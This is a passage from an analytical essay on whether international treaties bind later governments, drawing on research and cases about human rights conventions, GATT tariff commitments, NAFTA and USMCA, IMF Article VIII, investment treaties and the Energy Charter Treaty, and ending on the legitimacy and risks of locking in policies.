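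In another article that year, Lupu found that where courts were independent, members of the civil and political rights covenant showed more respect for freedoms such as speech and religion but did not torture less. He suggested that litigation protects torture victims less because they may have no evidence apart from their own testimony, whereas a newspaper can easily prove that the government closed it.

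Courtenay Conrad and Emily Ritter found in 2013 that ratifying the torture convention improved practice under leaders who were secure in office but had no effect under insecure ones. Ratification makes lawsuits more likely, which gives leaders a reason to repress less, but it can also encourage protest, which gives leaders who fear losing power a reason to repress more. If governments simply ratified treaties they already intended to follow, it is not obvious why the effect would depend on a leader's security, although secure leaders who ratify may also differ from secure leaders who do not. The finding is a problem for the idea that treaties lock in policies, because a junta that has just seized power is usually insecure.

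Most of these studies compare conduct before and after ratification, or between members and non-members. None directly measures whether a policy survived a hostile successor government. A treaty might improve average conduct without restraining the one government its drafters feared.

Research on international organisations comes closer to answering that question, but the results are not encouraging. Paul Poast and Johannes Urpelainen found in 2015 that membership helped new democracies consolidate but did little to prevent a return to authoritarian rule. In 2020, Anna Meyerrose found that backsliding, in which elected leaders weaken democratic institutions from within, was more likely in new democracies that belonged to organisations promoting democracy. She argues that these organisations deal mainly with the executive and strengthen it against parliament. She also argues that their membership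 rules settle many policies in advance, which leaves parties less to compete over and stunts their development.

Selection could explain part of Meyerrose's result. Fragile democracies may join more organisations because they are fragile, and would then backslide more often even if membership helped them a little. However, her argument identifies a real risk that a government joining a treaty to lock in its policies will weaken the domestic bodies that would otherwise resist its successor.

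### Do treaties fail exactly when a country needs them?

Treaties may restrain governments that care about courts and public opinion but fail against the dictators they were designed for. Before his work on the origins of the European Convention, Moravcsik concluded in *Explaining International Human Rights Regimes* (1995) that European institutions succeeded by improving democracies rather than by transforming undemocratic governments. They worked by shaming governments and by drawing national judges and legislators into enforcing the rules. Economic sanctions had a poor record. A new dictatorship can prevent shaming by suppressing the free press, and can stop judges from enforcing a treaty by ending their independence.

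The objection is largely right about regimes like the Greek junta, but many hostile successors face more constraints. Poland's Law and Justice party was elected, had to face another election, and governed a country that received large sums from the EU. Polish judges could also refer cases to the EU's Court of Justice, which the party did not control. Under those conditions, a fast interim order from that court saved the Supreme Court judges' jobs, though the government kept attacking judicial independence in other ways. Treaties seem most useful against governments that dismantle protections one at a time and still need votes or money.

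Pressure under a treaty can also make leaving easier than staying. Greece left when a vote on its expulsion was imminent, and Venezuela left after a run of unwelcome judgments. When a government leaves openly, voters and foreign governments can at least see what has happened, whereas a government that stays and ignores rulings keeps some of the respectability of membership. But if it stays, people can still bring complaints against it, as Russians did for 24 years. Whether that was better than expelling Russia earlier depends on how much one values compensation for individual victims when the system that harmed them remains in place.

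Treaties perhaps help most in restoring earlier policies, but the evidence for this is also hard to interpret. Greece had an organisation to rejoin, Hungary could cancel its exit with a short letter, and Poland's new government had billions of euros to gain from reform. In all three countries, though, the hostile government had already lost power, in Greece after a failed foreign intervention and in Hungary and Poland at an election. Each new government also wanted to return to the old policy, and might have restored much of it without a treaty.

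## Do trade and monetary agreements keep policy in place?

Denmark and its neighbours brought the case against Greece although none of them would gain from it. Enforcing trade agreements depends less on such goodwill, because a country that raises a tariff hurts exporters abroad, whose governments can retaliate. If treaties can hold later governments to a policy, trade agreements should be among the most likely to.

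The same feature makes motives harder to identify. In *The Economics of GATT*, Staiger (1999) reviews research on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty behind today's World Trade Organization (WTO). He notes that trade officials explain negotiations simply, saying that governments lower their own tariffs to get others to lower theirs. Economists have a version of this explanation. When a large country taxes imports, foreign exporters may cut their prices to keep selling there, so foreigners bear part of the cost. Each government therefore sets tariffs higher than it would if it bore the whole cost itself. A small country cannot shift costs to foreigners, so economists turned to domestic politics to explain why it might still want to limit its own tariffs.

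### Why give up the power to protect an industry?

Staiger and Tabellini (1987), in *Discretionary Trade Policy and Excessive Protection*, showed that even a well-meaning government can gain from losing the power to impose tariffs. Suppose cheap imports threaten 1,000 shoemakers. If they expect no tariff, 600 move to better-paid work and only those who would find moving hardest stay. If they expect a tariff, only 300 leave. The government then faces 700 poorly paid shoemakers. A tariff would raise their wages, and it is too late for it to influence who stays, so the government imposes it, as everybody expected. The country goes on making shoes that it could have bought for less. It would have done better under a rule that made the tariff impossible.

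In the second model, the temptation comes from lobbying. Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare (1996), in *The Value of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Political Pressures*, which appeared in a journal in 1998, asked why a government that profits from lobbyists' contributions would shut them out. The answer depends on when investors act. Suppose, as an illustration, that an industry pays the government 10 for a tariff whose immediate harm to the public the government values at 8. The government gains 2 from this bargain but loses 5 because investors who expected the tariff have already put too much money into the industry. The lobby does not compensate it for that loss, because the money was spent before they began to bargain. The government ends up 3 worse off than under free trade. If it could have extracted 16 from the lobby, it would have come out ahead and had no reason to bind itself. The governments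 with the most to gain from a trade agreement are therefore those that bargain badly with lobbies.

*A Political-Economy Theory of Trade Agreements* (Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare, 2005), a later paper by the same economists, models both the wish to resist domestic lobbies and the wish to lower foreign tariffs, which shift costs onto other countries. The wish to lower foreign tariffs produces an immediate tariff cut, and the wish to resist lobbies produces a gradual reduction afterwards. The reduction is gradual because owners of factories that cannot yet change use will pay to keep some protection for now, but not to keep it far into the future. The model also predicts deeper cuts where capital can move easily between industries. However, slow tariff cuts are weak evidence that a government wanted to resist lobbies, since it might phase them in only to give farmers time to adjust.

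These models concern time inconsistency rather than political uncertainty, but a rule that stops today's ministers from giving in to shoemakers would also bind their opponents if they later took office.

### American decisions under two GATT rules

Staiger and Tabellini tested their theory by comparing two kinds of decision the US government made under GATT. The first was which industries to exempt from tariff cuts in the Tokyo Round, a set of negotiations that ended in 1979. Members agreed to cut industrial tariffs by a formula that would lower a 14 per cent tariff to 7 per cent, but a government could exempt some industries from all or part of the cut. The second was whether to protect an industry under the escape clause, which lets a government do so temporarily if imports are injuring that industry.

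The Tokyo Round decisions were harder to revisit than decisions under the escape clause. The government announced the Tokyo Round tariff cuts before they began in 1980 and phased them in over as long as eight years. An industry that wanted a decision reversed in the first three years had to file an expensive escape-clause petition. The president made escape-clause decisions after many firms and workers had already responded to the imports. He reviewed the protection every year, and a disappointed industry could file a new petition after a year.

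If GATT rules worked as a commitment device, the government should have granted fewer exemptions in the Tokyo Round where protection would do most to keep workers in the wrong industry. In the model, this harm is greater when an industry's wage bill is large relative to national spending on its product. The wage bill should not affect protection under the escape clause, because workers have already chosen their industry by then.

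*Rules versus Discretion in Trade Policy* (Staiger and Tabellini, 1991), an early version of the study, covered 201 industries in the Tokyo Round and 40 escape-clause decisions, 15 of which led to protection. For the Tokyo Round, the wage-bill measure had the predicted negative sign in three of four versions of the analysis, but was statistically significant in only one. For the escape clause, the sign was never negative. A simpler test using an industry's average wage found a significant negative relationship in the Tokyo Round and none under the escape clause. Staiger and Tabellini called these results "far from conclusive". In the final version, *Do Gatt Rules Help Governments Make Domestic Commitments?* (1999), they concluded more firmly that GATT rules let the US government make commitments it could not have made otherwise.

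The absence of a relationship under the escape clause may reflect the small sample of forty decisions. Industries also chose whether to petition, and those that did may have differed from those that did not. Michael Moore, an economist who commented on the 1991 version, added that Congress decides how much discretion a president has over trade, so American law might explain part of the difference that the study attributes to GATT. The comparison suggests that officials took more account of long-run costs when they expected their decisions to last, but it does not test whether a hostile successor kept the tariff cuts.

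Even a government that keeps its tariff promises can protect an industry by other means. In 1981, for example, the Reagan administration protected American carmakers by persuading Japan to limit its car exports to the United States. Limão and Tovar Rodriguez, in *Policy Choice*, found that tariff commitments in trade agreements made non-tariff barriers more likely and more restrictive, but not by enough to cancel the effect of the commitments. A treaty can therefore keep protection lower than it would otherwise have been, even when a government partly evades it.

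### What exporters did once the threat of tariffs fell

A firm that spends money entering a foreign market needs to know what tariffs it will face years later. If a treaty makes future tariffs more certain, exports may grow even if current tariffs stay the same. Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão tested this in two studies.

The first study (2015) examines Portugal, which joined the European Community in 1986. Most of its industrial goods had already entered the Community without tariffs, but exporters could not be sure this would last. Handley and Limão used records of individual firms to compare industries by how much they stood to lose if the old tariff preferences ended. They concluded that accession explained a large part of the growth in Portuguese firms' entry into the Community market and their sales there, and that much of this effect came from removing the uncertainty.

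Their second study (2017) examined China's entry to the WTO in December 2001. The United States had applied its normal tariffs to Chinese goods since 1980, but had to renew this treatment every year. During the 1990s the House of Representatives voted three times to revoke it. The normal tariff averaged about 4 per cent in 2000, and revocation would have raised the average tariff on Chinese goods to about 31 per cent. After China joined, the United States made the normal rates permanent.

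The tariff increase that China risked varied between products, so Handley and Limão could test whether exports grew faster where the threat had been greater. They estimated that the reduced threat explained more than a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005, and that it benefited American consumers as much as a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points would have. The design cannot fully separate the effect of China's WTO membership from that of the American statute that made normal tariff rates permanent, because the two took effect at about the same time. The estimates also show that firms expected low tariffs to last, but not that a later government wanted to raise them and could not.

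That test came in 2018, when Donald Trump's first administration began imposing new tariffs on most Chinese goods, using a law against unfair trade practices and leaving the normal-rates statute in place. A WTO panel ruled against the tariffs in September 2020, but the United States appealed to a body that no longer had enough judges to hear the case. Joe Biden's administration kept the tariffs. The commitment had held through two presidencies, and firms that invested in 2002 may have earned back their money many times over, but it did not stop a government that was determined to raise tariffs.

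### Trade agreements and the survival of democracy

Trade agreements might also protect democracy by making power less valuable to those who would seize it, as Xuepeng Liu and Emanuel Ornelas argue in *Free Trade Agreements and the Consolidation of Democracy* (2014). A group planning a coup may hope to reward itself and its allies with protected markets. A free trade agreement removes much of that reward, so the group has less reason to attempt the coup. In the earlier trade-off between sovereignty cost and political uncertainty, the treaty lowers r, the chance that a hostile successor takes power, as well as making the policy harder to reverse.

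In data on 116 countries from 1960 to 2007, they found that governments of less stable democracies made greater commitments to free trade agreements, and that democracies with greater commitments lasted longer. Both findings fit the lock-in account, the first as to why governments make these commitments and the second as to their effect.

The second finding has other possible explanations. Trade agreements and democracies both spread quickly after the Cold War. Trade partners can also defend a democracy directly. In April 1996, when General Lino Oviedo tried to force out Paraguay's elected president, Argentina and Brazil warned that the country could lose its place in Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, and the attempt failed. Liu and Ornelas's mechanism would have had to work earlier, by making the presidency less worth taking. Their explanation also fits juntas that want money more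 closely than it fits juntas that mainly fear communism or prosecution.

### What NAFTA was meant to secure in Mexico

Mexico is the standard example of a country that used a trade agreement to lock in its reforms. During the debt crisis of 1982, its government nationalised the banks and required a licence for practically every import. The next president, Miguel de la Madrid, began to open the economy. Mexico joined GATT in 1986, and by the end of 1987 it had cut its highest tariff from 100 to 20 per cent. His successor, Carlos Salinas, took office in 1988 after a disputed election in which his main rival, Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, had campaigned against the reforms. Salinas sold state companies, including the banks, and sought a trade agreement with the United States. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which also included Canada, took effect in January 1994.

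In a footnote, Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare cite Fernando Salas and Jaime Zabludovsky for the view that NAFTA's main benefit to Mexico was to strengthen its commitment to open trade and investment. As one of Mexico's chief negotiators, Zabludovsky was well placed to know, but he and Salas were writing ten years later about a policy he had helped to make. Mexico also wanted secure access to the American market and more foreign investment, and all three aims would have led Salinas to sign.

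The first test of NAFTA came within a year. In December 1994 the peso collapsed, and Mexico entered a deep recession. In 1995 Ernesto Zedillo's government raised tariffs to as much as 35 per cent on about 500 products, mainly clothing, shoes and leather goods, but only for countries that had no trade agreement with Mexico. Its tariffs on American and Canadian goods continued to fall on schedule. Since the same government treated the same kinds of product differently by country of origin during one crisis, this is better evidence that NAFTA constrained Mexico than a simple comparison with 1982. But Mexico was also receiving a large American rescue loan, and would have been reluctant to offend its lender.

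Later presidents from two parties kept NAFTA. In 2003 farmers demanded that Vicente Fox renegotiate the agriculture chapter, and he refused. In the 2006 election Andrés Manuel López Obrador promised not to fully open the maize and bean markets in 2008, as the agreement required. He lost by less than one percentage point, and the markets opened on time. If he had won, Mexico would have had the kind of hostile successor that Salinas presumably feared.

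By the time López Obrador won the presidency in 2018, he supported North American free trade, and his representative joined the talks to replace NAFTA. Mexican factories had spent a quarter of a century building supply chains that crossed the border, so leaving would have hurt workers whose support he needed. This may be the most durable form of lock-in, because the treaty had helped create a group of people with a reason to defend it. But he might have accepted open trade without any treaty, as many left-wing leaders elsewhere did.

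López Obrador was less accommodating on energy, which NAFTA had largely left under state control. His predecessor, Enrique Peña Nieto, had opened oil and electricity to private companies in 2013, but in 2021 López Obrador's government passed a law favouring the state electricity company. The United States and Canada demanded formal consultations in 2022 but never took the case to a panel. In 2024, under López Obrador's successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, Mexico wrote the company's privileged position into the constitution. Mexico has kept its tariff promises, which are precise and easy to check, while the energy reform, which had weaker protection in the treaty, lasted less than a decade. In January 2026 Sheinbaum's government raised tariffs to as much as 50 per cent on many products from China and other countries without a trade agreement with Mexico, much as Zedillo's had done in 1995.

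### Did the agreement bind the United States?

Trump threatened to leave NAFTA in 2017 and then negotiated its replacement, the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect on 1 July 2020. Outlook India's *Trump Buries His Own North American Trade Deal* (2026) lists the main changes for cars: 75 per cent of a vehicle's components must come from North America, and workers earning at least $16 an hour must make 40 to 45 per cent of its content. The agreement expires after 16 years unless all three governments agree to extend it, and they first had to consider doing so after six.

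In two disputes, the USMCA constrained Mexico more than the United States. In December 2024 a panel ruled against Mexico's ban on genetically modified maize in tortillas and dough, and Mexico withdrew the ban within two months. In a report released in January 2023, an earlier panel had ruled against the way the United States calculated the North American content of cars, but two years later the United States had still not changed its method.

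The difference probably reflects what each country could do about a breach. More than four fifths of Mexico's exports go to the United States, so American retaliation would do it severe damage. The United States depends on its neighbours too, though much less. FreightWaves' *USMCA enters uncertain future after U.S. rejects automatic renewal* (2026) puts two-way US trade in 2025 at $873 billion with Mexico and $713 billion with Canada. A weaker country can sometimes force a stronger one to comply if it chooses its targets well. In 2009 Mexico put tariffs on $2.4 billion of American goods because the United States was keeping out Mexican lorries in breach of NAFTA. Two years later the two governments settled the dispute, and the lorries began to cross. But the dispute involved one narrow rule, which the administration in Washington was not strongly committed to breaking.

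In March 2025 Trump's second administration imposed 25 per cent tariffs on most Mexican and Canadian goods under a US emergency law, then within days exempted goods that met the USMCA's rules of origin. Canada retaliated, but dropped most of its counter-tariffs that September while the American tariffs remained. Mexico did not retaliate. The treaty had not stopped the tariffs, but in February 2026 the US Supreme Court did, ruling that the emergency law did not authorise tariffs at all.

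Separate US tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars rest on a national security law, Section 232, and apply even to many goods that comply with the USMCA. In a 2018 side letter, the United States had promised to exempt 2.6 million Mexican passenger vehicles a year from any such tariff on cars. The USMCA lets each government take measures it considers necessary for its own security, which makes a breach hard to prove. *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the United States was charging a 50 per cent tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods.

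At the USMCA's six-year review on 1 July 2026, Canada and Mexico wanted to extend the agreement for another 16 years, but the United States refused. The Trump administration said the agreement had failed to reduce American trade deficits and protect manufacturing. National Law Review's *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews but Does Not Alter Current Trade* (2026) explains that the refusal leaves the USMCA in force until July 2036 but requires annual reviews until the three governments agree to extend it. Any of them can still leave with six months' notice, which the United States has not given.

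Exporters still benefit from the USMCA because goods that meet its rules of origin enter on better terms. But The Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026) warns that companies may hesitate to invest even though the rules have not changed, and that the United States could use the yearly reviews to demand concessions. If Handley and Limão are right about Portugal and China, this uncertainty could reduce trade before any further tariff takes effect.

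American power helps a Mexican government bind its successors, because it deters them from breaking the agreement whether or not the United States keeps its own promises. But supporters of open trade in Mexico also need to show voters what the country gets in return. If American tariffs keep rising, a later Mexican government would lose less by leaving, and the protection Salinas arranged for his trade policies would weaken even if Mexico's government changed nothing.

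### Does IMF Article VIII constrain or screen?

The best-known dispute about whether a treaty binds its members concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. It bars governments from restricting payments for imports, services and other current transactions, or running several exchange rates at once, without the Fund's approval. Article XIV, a transitional provision, let members keep existing restrictions until they felt ready to remove them. Once a government accepts Article VIII, later governments cannot go back to Article XIV, so acceptance looks like a strong form of lock-in.

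Beth Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to restrict payments than those that had not, controlling for economic conditions. She argued that acceptance raised the reputational penalty for new restrictions, since investors and other governments would notice the broken promise. She also found, less expectedly, that democracies were less likely than other states to comply, as Kiesow Cortez notes. Elections may make lock-in attractive by bringing changes of government, but they may also give ministers reasons to break the rule.

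Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that Article VIII mainly screened for governments that were already able and willing to comply. The Fund's staff waited to encourage acceptance until a government had removed most restrictions and its finances looked sound. Some of what the staff knew, such as how serious a finance minister was about reform, does not appear in any dataset. Von Stein therefore used a statistical model that estimates how closely the unobserved influences on joining and on compliance are related. She found a strong relationship, and once she accounted for it, Article VIII had little effect of its own.

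Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year, using matching to compare members with non-members that had been about equally likely to accept Article VIII, based on their measured characteristics. The gap in behaviour remained, and they concluded that the commitment did constrain governments.

An invented example shows why the two methods can disagree. Suppose members restrict payments in 20 per cent of years and non-members in 60 per cent, a gap of 40 percentage points. Matching countries with similar reserves, growth and trade might raise the members' rate to 25 per cent and lower the non-members' to 50 per cent, narrowing the gap to 25 points. Simmons and Hopkins would attribute this remaining gap to the treaty. Von Stein would say that most of it could still reflect differences between the countries that the matching missed. Her method is meant to account for these differences, but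 it requires an assumption about how they are distributed, and a wrong assumption could hide a real effect. Matching assumes that nothing important is missing from the data. More observations of the same kind would not settle which assumption is closer to the truth.

Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and Camber Warren took a more useful approach in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (2009). They examined what happened when a country's government moved to the left of the one that had accepted Article VIII, assuming that left-wing governments are generally more willing to control payments. Members remained less likely to impose restrictions even after such a shift. Screening explains this less easily, because the Fund's staff assessed the government that joined and could not have assessed its successors, though they may have judged how stable the country's policy was likely to be. Left-wing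 governments are also an imperfect proxy for hostile ones, particularly in the 1990s, when many of them had come to favour open economies.

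## What do investment treaties show about strong lock-in and its costs?

Under most investment treaties, a company that loses money because a government breaks its commitments can bring a case itself. If the government breaks IMF or WTO commitments instead, the company cannot sue under those agreements and has to persuade its own government to act. Investment treaties are therefore unusually hard for a later government to ignore, which makes them useful for studying both the strength of lock-in and its drawbacks.

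In a bilateral investment treaty, each state promises to treat the other's investors fairly and to compensate them if it takes their property. *Divided We Fall, United We Prosper?* (McWard and Park, 2024) counts 2,898 signed treaties, 2,343 of them in force when the data were collected.

### How a company can hold a later government to a treaty

Suppose a government that favours mining signs a treaty with a richer country, and a company from that country spends €300 million on a copper mine. The government then loses an election to a party that has promised to ban open-pit mining. The ban passes and the mine closes. The company can claim indirect expropriation, meaning that the ban has made the mine worthless even though the government has not seized it. According to McWard and Park, most claims that investors bring against democracies allege indirect expropriation.

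After a waiting period for negotiations, the company files its claim, often at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which is part of the World Bank. Each side usually chooses one arbitrator, and a third presides. The three arbitrators decide whether the treaty covers the mine, whether the state broke the treaty and, if so, how much the state owes. The state cannot appeal against an ICSID award, though it can ask a separate committee to annul it on a few narrow grounds.

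If the state still refuses to pay, the company can take the award to the courts of any of the more than 150 countries that belong to the ICSID Convention. Those courts must enforce the payment as if one of their own judges had ordered it. They can let the company seize the state's commercial property in that country, though immunity rules generally protect embassies and central bank reserves.

Most treaties lack this kind of enforcement. The Greek prisoners of 1967 had to wait for Denmark and its neighbours to take up their case, whereas the mining company needs no government's help. The new government also can't protect itself by filling its own courts with allies, as Chávez did in Venezuela, because judges abroad can enforce the award. Leaving the treaty wouldn't quickly end the government's obligations either, because most investment treaties have survival clauses.

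However, tribunals normally order compensation, not repeal, so the treaty puts a price on changing the policy. If the new government values the ban at €500 million and expects to owe €300 million, it will ban the mine and pay. Bolivia's governments privatised many companies in the 1990s, and a treaty protecting American investors came into force in 2001. Evo Morales, who became president in 2006, nationalised companies anyway. He ended the treaty in 2012, but it protected existing American investments for another ten years, so the commitment lasted far longer than the privatisation policy.

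A determined government can also delay payment. Argentina lost several cases over its response to its 2001–2002 economic crisis, and did not settle five of the awards until 2013, at a discount. Investors facing such a delay may want to sell their awards. But according to Mondaq's *Oil & Gas In 2026*, an English court ruled in a case against Spain in November 2025 that investors cannot transfer awards of this kind.

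### Did governments mean to bind their successors?

McWard and Park argue that what investors fear in a developing democracy depends on which party governs. Under a right-wing government, they worry that the opposition will win the next election and regulate them, so the leader signs a treaty to bind the opposition. This requires a friendly majority in the legislature, because the opposition will not vote to restrict itself. Under a left-wing government, investors worry that the government will give in to its own supporters, so the leader signs a treaty to bind her own party. She needs votes from the right, because many of her own legislators will object.

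They tested this on 54 developing democracies between 1975 and 2020. Their estimates imply that, among leaders with a legislative majority, those on the right signed about five times as many treaties a year as the others. Among leaders without a majority, those on the right signed only about a fifth more. Left-wing leaders signed 84 per cent fewer than other leaders when they controlled the legislature and 44 per cent fewer when they did not.

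The lock-in account predicts this pattern, but right-wing governments may simply like investment treaties and pass them when they have the votes. To check this, McWard and Park looked at non-democracies, where leaders have less reason to worry about the next election. They found no link between right-wing leadership and signing, which supports the lock-in account. The results for ratification are weaker because they disappear under the most demanding statistical tests. This matters because a treaty doesn't bind later governments unless it is ratified. President Fernando Henrique Cardoso's government in Brazil, for example, signed several investment treaties in the 1990s, but none was ever ratified.

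Treaties signed in the best conditions for lock-in, by right-wing leaders with a legislative majority, also proved less durable. Those that right-wing leaders signed without a majority ended at a rate about a third lower. McWard and Park suggest that a leader who must satisfy a sceptical legislature can insist on better terms abroad, which leads to fewer claims and less need to renegotiate. They expect most treaties that end to be replaced by a new version, so an early end does not necessarily mean that the policy failed.

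*Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) reports Daniel Blake's 2013 finding that leaders with longer time horizons sign less binding investment treaties, which leave them more freedom to change policy. A leader who expects to be in office in ten years expects to live with the constraint, while one who expects to leave soon does not. The finding is consistent with deliberate lock-in, but also with a short-sighted leader who wants to announce new factories before an election and does not care what happens to the next government.

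Huikuri and Shim looked at the exit terms of 2,536 investment treaties. They added the initial term, the notice period and the survival clause to measure how long a government would remain bound if it gave notice the day after ratifying. This period ranged from six months to 51 years. Only 3 per cent of the treaties let a state give notice at any time, while 35 per cent allow it only during a set window. Oman's treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg has a twelve-month window, and a government that misses it must wait another 20 years.

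Huikuri and Shim argue that capital-exporting countries, which they identify by the larger economy in each pair, have the most influence over the text, so these terms may not reflect governments' desire to bind their own successors. Democratic exporters demanded longer commitments from less democratic partners, though the difference was small given the range. Huikuri and Shim estimate that the most democratic exporters obtained commitments about 2.7 years longer from the least democratic partners than from the most democratic ones. They also argue that democratic exporters want easy exits for themselves because they cannot predict what their own voters will want later. If so, these governments try to keep their successors free when they negotiate.

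Many of the countries on the other side may not have thought about successors. Huikuri and Shim cite 2013 research by Lauge Poulsen and Emma Aisbett, which found that many governments did not fully understand what they were signing. The first claims by investors surprised these governments and made them more cautious about new treaties. A government that did not know about the penalties cannot have chosen the treaty because of them. This is a serious problem for the lock-in account, since states signed most of these treaties in the 1990s, before most of those states had faced a claim. The objection is weaker for governments that kept signing treaties after losing a case.

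### The Energy Charter Treaty

The Energy Charter Treaty bound governments that its negotiators had hardly worried about. States signed it in 1994, partly to reassure Western energy companies that post-communist governments would not seize their investments. Yet in about 70 per cent of the 162 cases known by the end of 2023, investors from one EU country brought claims against another EU country, according to Mondaq's *What Options Remain For Investor-State Arbitration Under The ECT?*.

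Many recent cases concern cuts to renewable energy subsidies. Romania, for example, paid about €51 million to renewable producers in 2024, according to Jurnalul's *Procesele cu „regenerabilii”, cele mai costisitoare*. The treaty can therefore protect green policies, as well as fossil fuel projects, from a later government.

Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty on 1 January 2016, but the treaty's survival clause protects earlier investments for 20 years after the exit. Days before the exit took effect, the Italian parliament banned oil and gas production within 12 nautical miles of the coast. The ban covered the Ombrina Mare field in the Adriatic, which the British company Rockhopper wanted to develop. Rockhopper began arbitration in 2017, more than a year after Italy left the treaty. In August 2022 the tribunal ordered Italy to pay €190 million plus interest, according to Climate Case Chart's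 *Rockhopper v. Italy*.

On 2 June 2025 a committee annulled the entire award because the tribunal had not been properly constituted, according to the case summary *Rockhopper Italia S.p.A., Rockhopper Mediterranean Ltd, and Rockhopper Exploration Plc*. Campaigners still cite the award as an example of what the treaty can do. The committee did not decide whether the ban broke the treaty. Rockhopper is due €31 million from its insurance against annulment and has begun a new case, according to IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026). A new tribunal is in place, so ten years after leaving the treaty, Italy still does not know what the ban will cost.

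The case also does not show that the treaty kept Italian policy in place, since parliament passed the ban while Italy was still a member. Germany also closed its nuclear power stations despite a claim by the Swedish company Vattenfall for billions of euros. Germany settled in 2021 and paid Vattenfall about €1.4 billion, but rulings by its own constitutional court had also required compensation.

France may be a better example of a treaty changing a policy. In 2017 its environment minister, Nicolas Hulot, backed a bill to end fossil fuel extraction. The New Republic's *The Obscure Treaty That Could Kill a Global Green Recovery* reports that the Canadian company Vermilion threatened a treaty claim, and that the government then weakened the bill to let companies keep renewing permits until 2040. The timing suggests that the threat had an effect, but ordinary lobbying by oil companies could also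 explain the change. Calamita and Berman (2022) point out in *The Internalisation of Investment Treaties and the Rule of Law Promise* that no empirical research had supported the common argument that governments consider their treaty obligations in everyday decisions for fear of being sued.

The treaty's members began talks on a revised text in 2017, before they started to leave in large numbers. France, Germany and several others lost patience and left, and the EU itself withdrew on 28 June 2025. The remaining members had approved a revised text in December 2024, but three quarters of them must ratify it before it fully enters into force.

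In January 2026 the European Commission sent formal notices to the 16 EU countries that were still members of the Energy Charter Treaty, arguing that only the EU had the power to belong to it. Latvia had considered staying in the revised treaty until the notice arrived, but its parliament voted on 15 October to leave, according to the Latvian news site bb.lv. On 5 November Finland's government also proposed leaving. Hannes Snellman's *Finland Proposes Withdrawal From The Energy Charter Treaty* (2026) reports that the treaty by then had 41 member states, down from more than 50, and that seven of the 41 had given notice of withdrawal. Finland expects its exit to change little, since its bilateral treaties with most non-EU members give investors similar protection.

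In February 2026 the EU and all its members except Hungary signed an agreement that investors from one EU country cannot use the treaty to bring claims against another. Mondaq's *Intra-EU Energy Arbitration After Komstroy* adds that, under the agreement, the survival clause has no effect between them. Some tribunals had already ignored a similar ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, so investors may still win awards, but they will struggle to collect the money inside the EU. The agreement does not cover Swiss or Japanese companies, so the clause has weakened only where the investor's home government also wanted to escape it.

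### Is it legitimate to bind one's opponents?

In a blog post quoted in niepelt.ch's *Good and Bad International Commitments*, the economist Dani Rodrik approves of a government using an international commitment to restrain itself when it knows it will otherwise give in to lobbyists. But he thinks a commitment meant to bind present or future opponents has "much less democratic legitimacy", because it favours one set of interests over another and the opponents may have better ideas. By this standard, the left-wing leader in McWard and Park's account acts more legitimately than the right-wing one.

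The distinction is hard to apply to treaties, because a left-wing leader who signs one to restrain her own party also restrains whoever defeats it. A government's self-restraint may also hurt people other than lobbyists, such as shoemakers who would have earned higher wages under a tariff. Rodrik's objection is stronger when it concerns who took part in the decision. In an excerpt published in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, he complains that parliaments often vote on trade agreements with little discussion simply because the agreements are international. This complaint applies even more to investment treaties that ministers themselves did not understand.

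Constitutions also bind future opponents, and few democrats object to constitutions as such. In a column published by Il Sole 24 Ore (2011), Rodrik concedes that reducing the discretion of elected politicians can sometimes improve democracy, as when they delegate decisions to independent bodies. But the comparison with constitutions is convincing only for treaties that won similarly broad support, or that a later majority can leave within a reasonable time. A constitution usually needs broad agreement to adopt, and a large enough majority can later amend it at home. An investment treaty may pass with an ordinary majority and little debate, and if it has a 20-year survival clause, even a unanimous parliament cannot remove the obligation without the other side's consent.

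A stronger reply is that some treaties protect democracy itself. A treaty that stops a government from cancelling elections or closing newspapers restricts that government but preserves voters' power to replace it. Rodrik's worry that successors may have better ideas has little force here, because voters need elections to judge whose ideas are better. This reply works for the central guarantees of the European Convention on Human Rights, such as free elections. It is less persuasive for rulings on deportation, where people who accept democracy disagree about what rights require, and it does not justify a treaty that protects an investor's oilfield.

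A different defence of investment treaties is that governments routinely bind their successors by borrowing money and signing contracts. If a country has gained jobs and taxes from a mine because it promised to protect the company that owns it, a new government should not be able to keep the gains and cancel the promise. This is a good argument for repaying what the company spent, but a weaker one for paying profits it had only hoped to earn, and Rockhopper claimed both.

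Rodrik also asks whether a policy harms other countries enough to justify an international rule. Rodrik's *Putting Global Governance in Its Place* argues that the case for such rules is strongest for shared global resources and for policies by which a country gains at its neighbours' expense. Seizing a foreign company's factory without payment arguably belongs in the second group, but a drilling ban that treats local and foreign companies alike does not, even if it costs a foreign company money.

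### When the policy turns out to be wrong

Even a legitimate commitment may protect a bad policy. The earlier inequality, in which a government joins if r · h · V exceeds the sovereignty cost S, assumed that the policy was worth keeping. Suppose the pesticide ban might be a mistake, perhaps because farmers switch to a chemical that harms the river more. Keeping the ban is worth 100 if it works and −150 if it does not. If the chance of a mistake is 20 per cent, the ban's expected value falls from 100 to 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 = 50. With r at 0.5 and h at 0.4, the expected gain from the treaty is 10, still more than the sovereignty cost of 5.

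But this calculation leaves out how voters and politicians respond to failure. Suppose the opponents of the ban have a 40 per cent chance of winning if it works and a 90 per cent chance if it fails. Their overall chance is still 50 per cent (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9), but when they win, the chance that the ban has failed is 0.18 / 0.5, or 36 per cent. The expected value of keeping the ban is then only 10, so the treaty gains the government 2, and the government should not join.

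A treaty matters most when a later government wants to reverse a policy, which is also when the policy is most likely to have gone wrong. A government that judges the risk of error only by what it knows when it signs will therefore bind its successors too tightly. This danger is greatest in fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as frontier AI.

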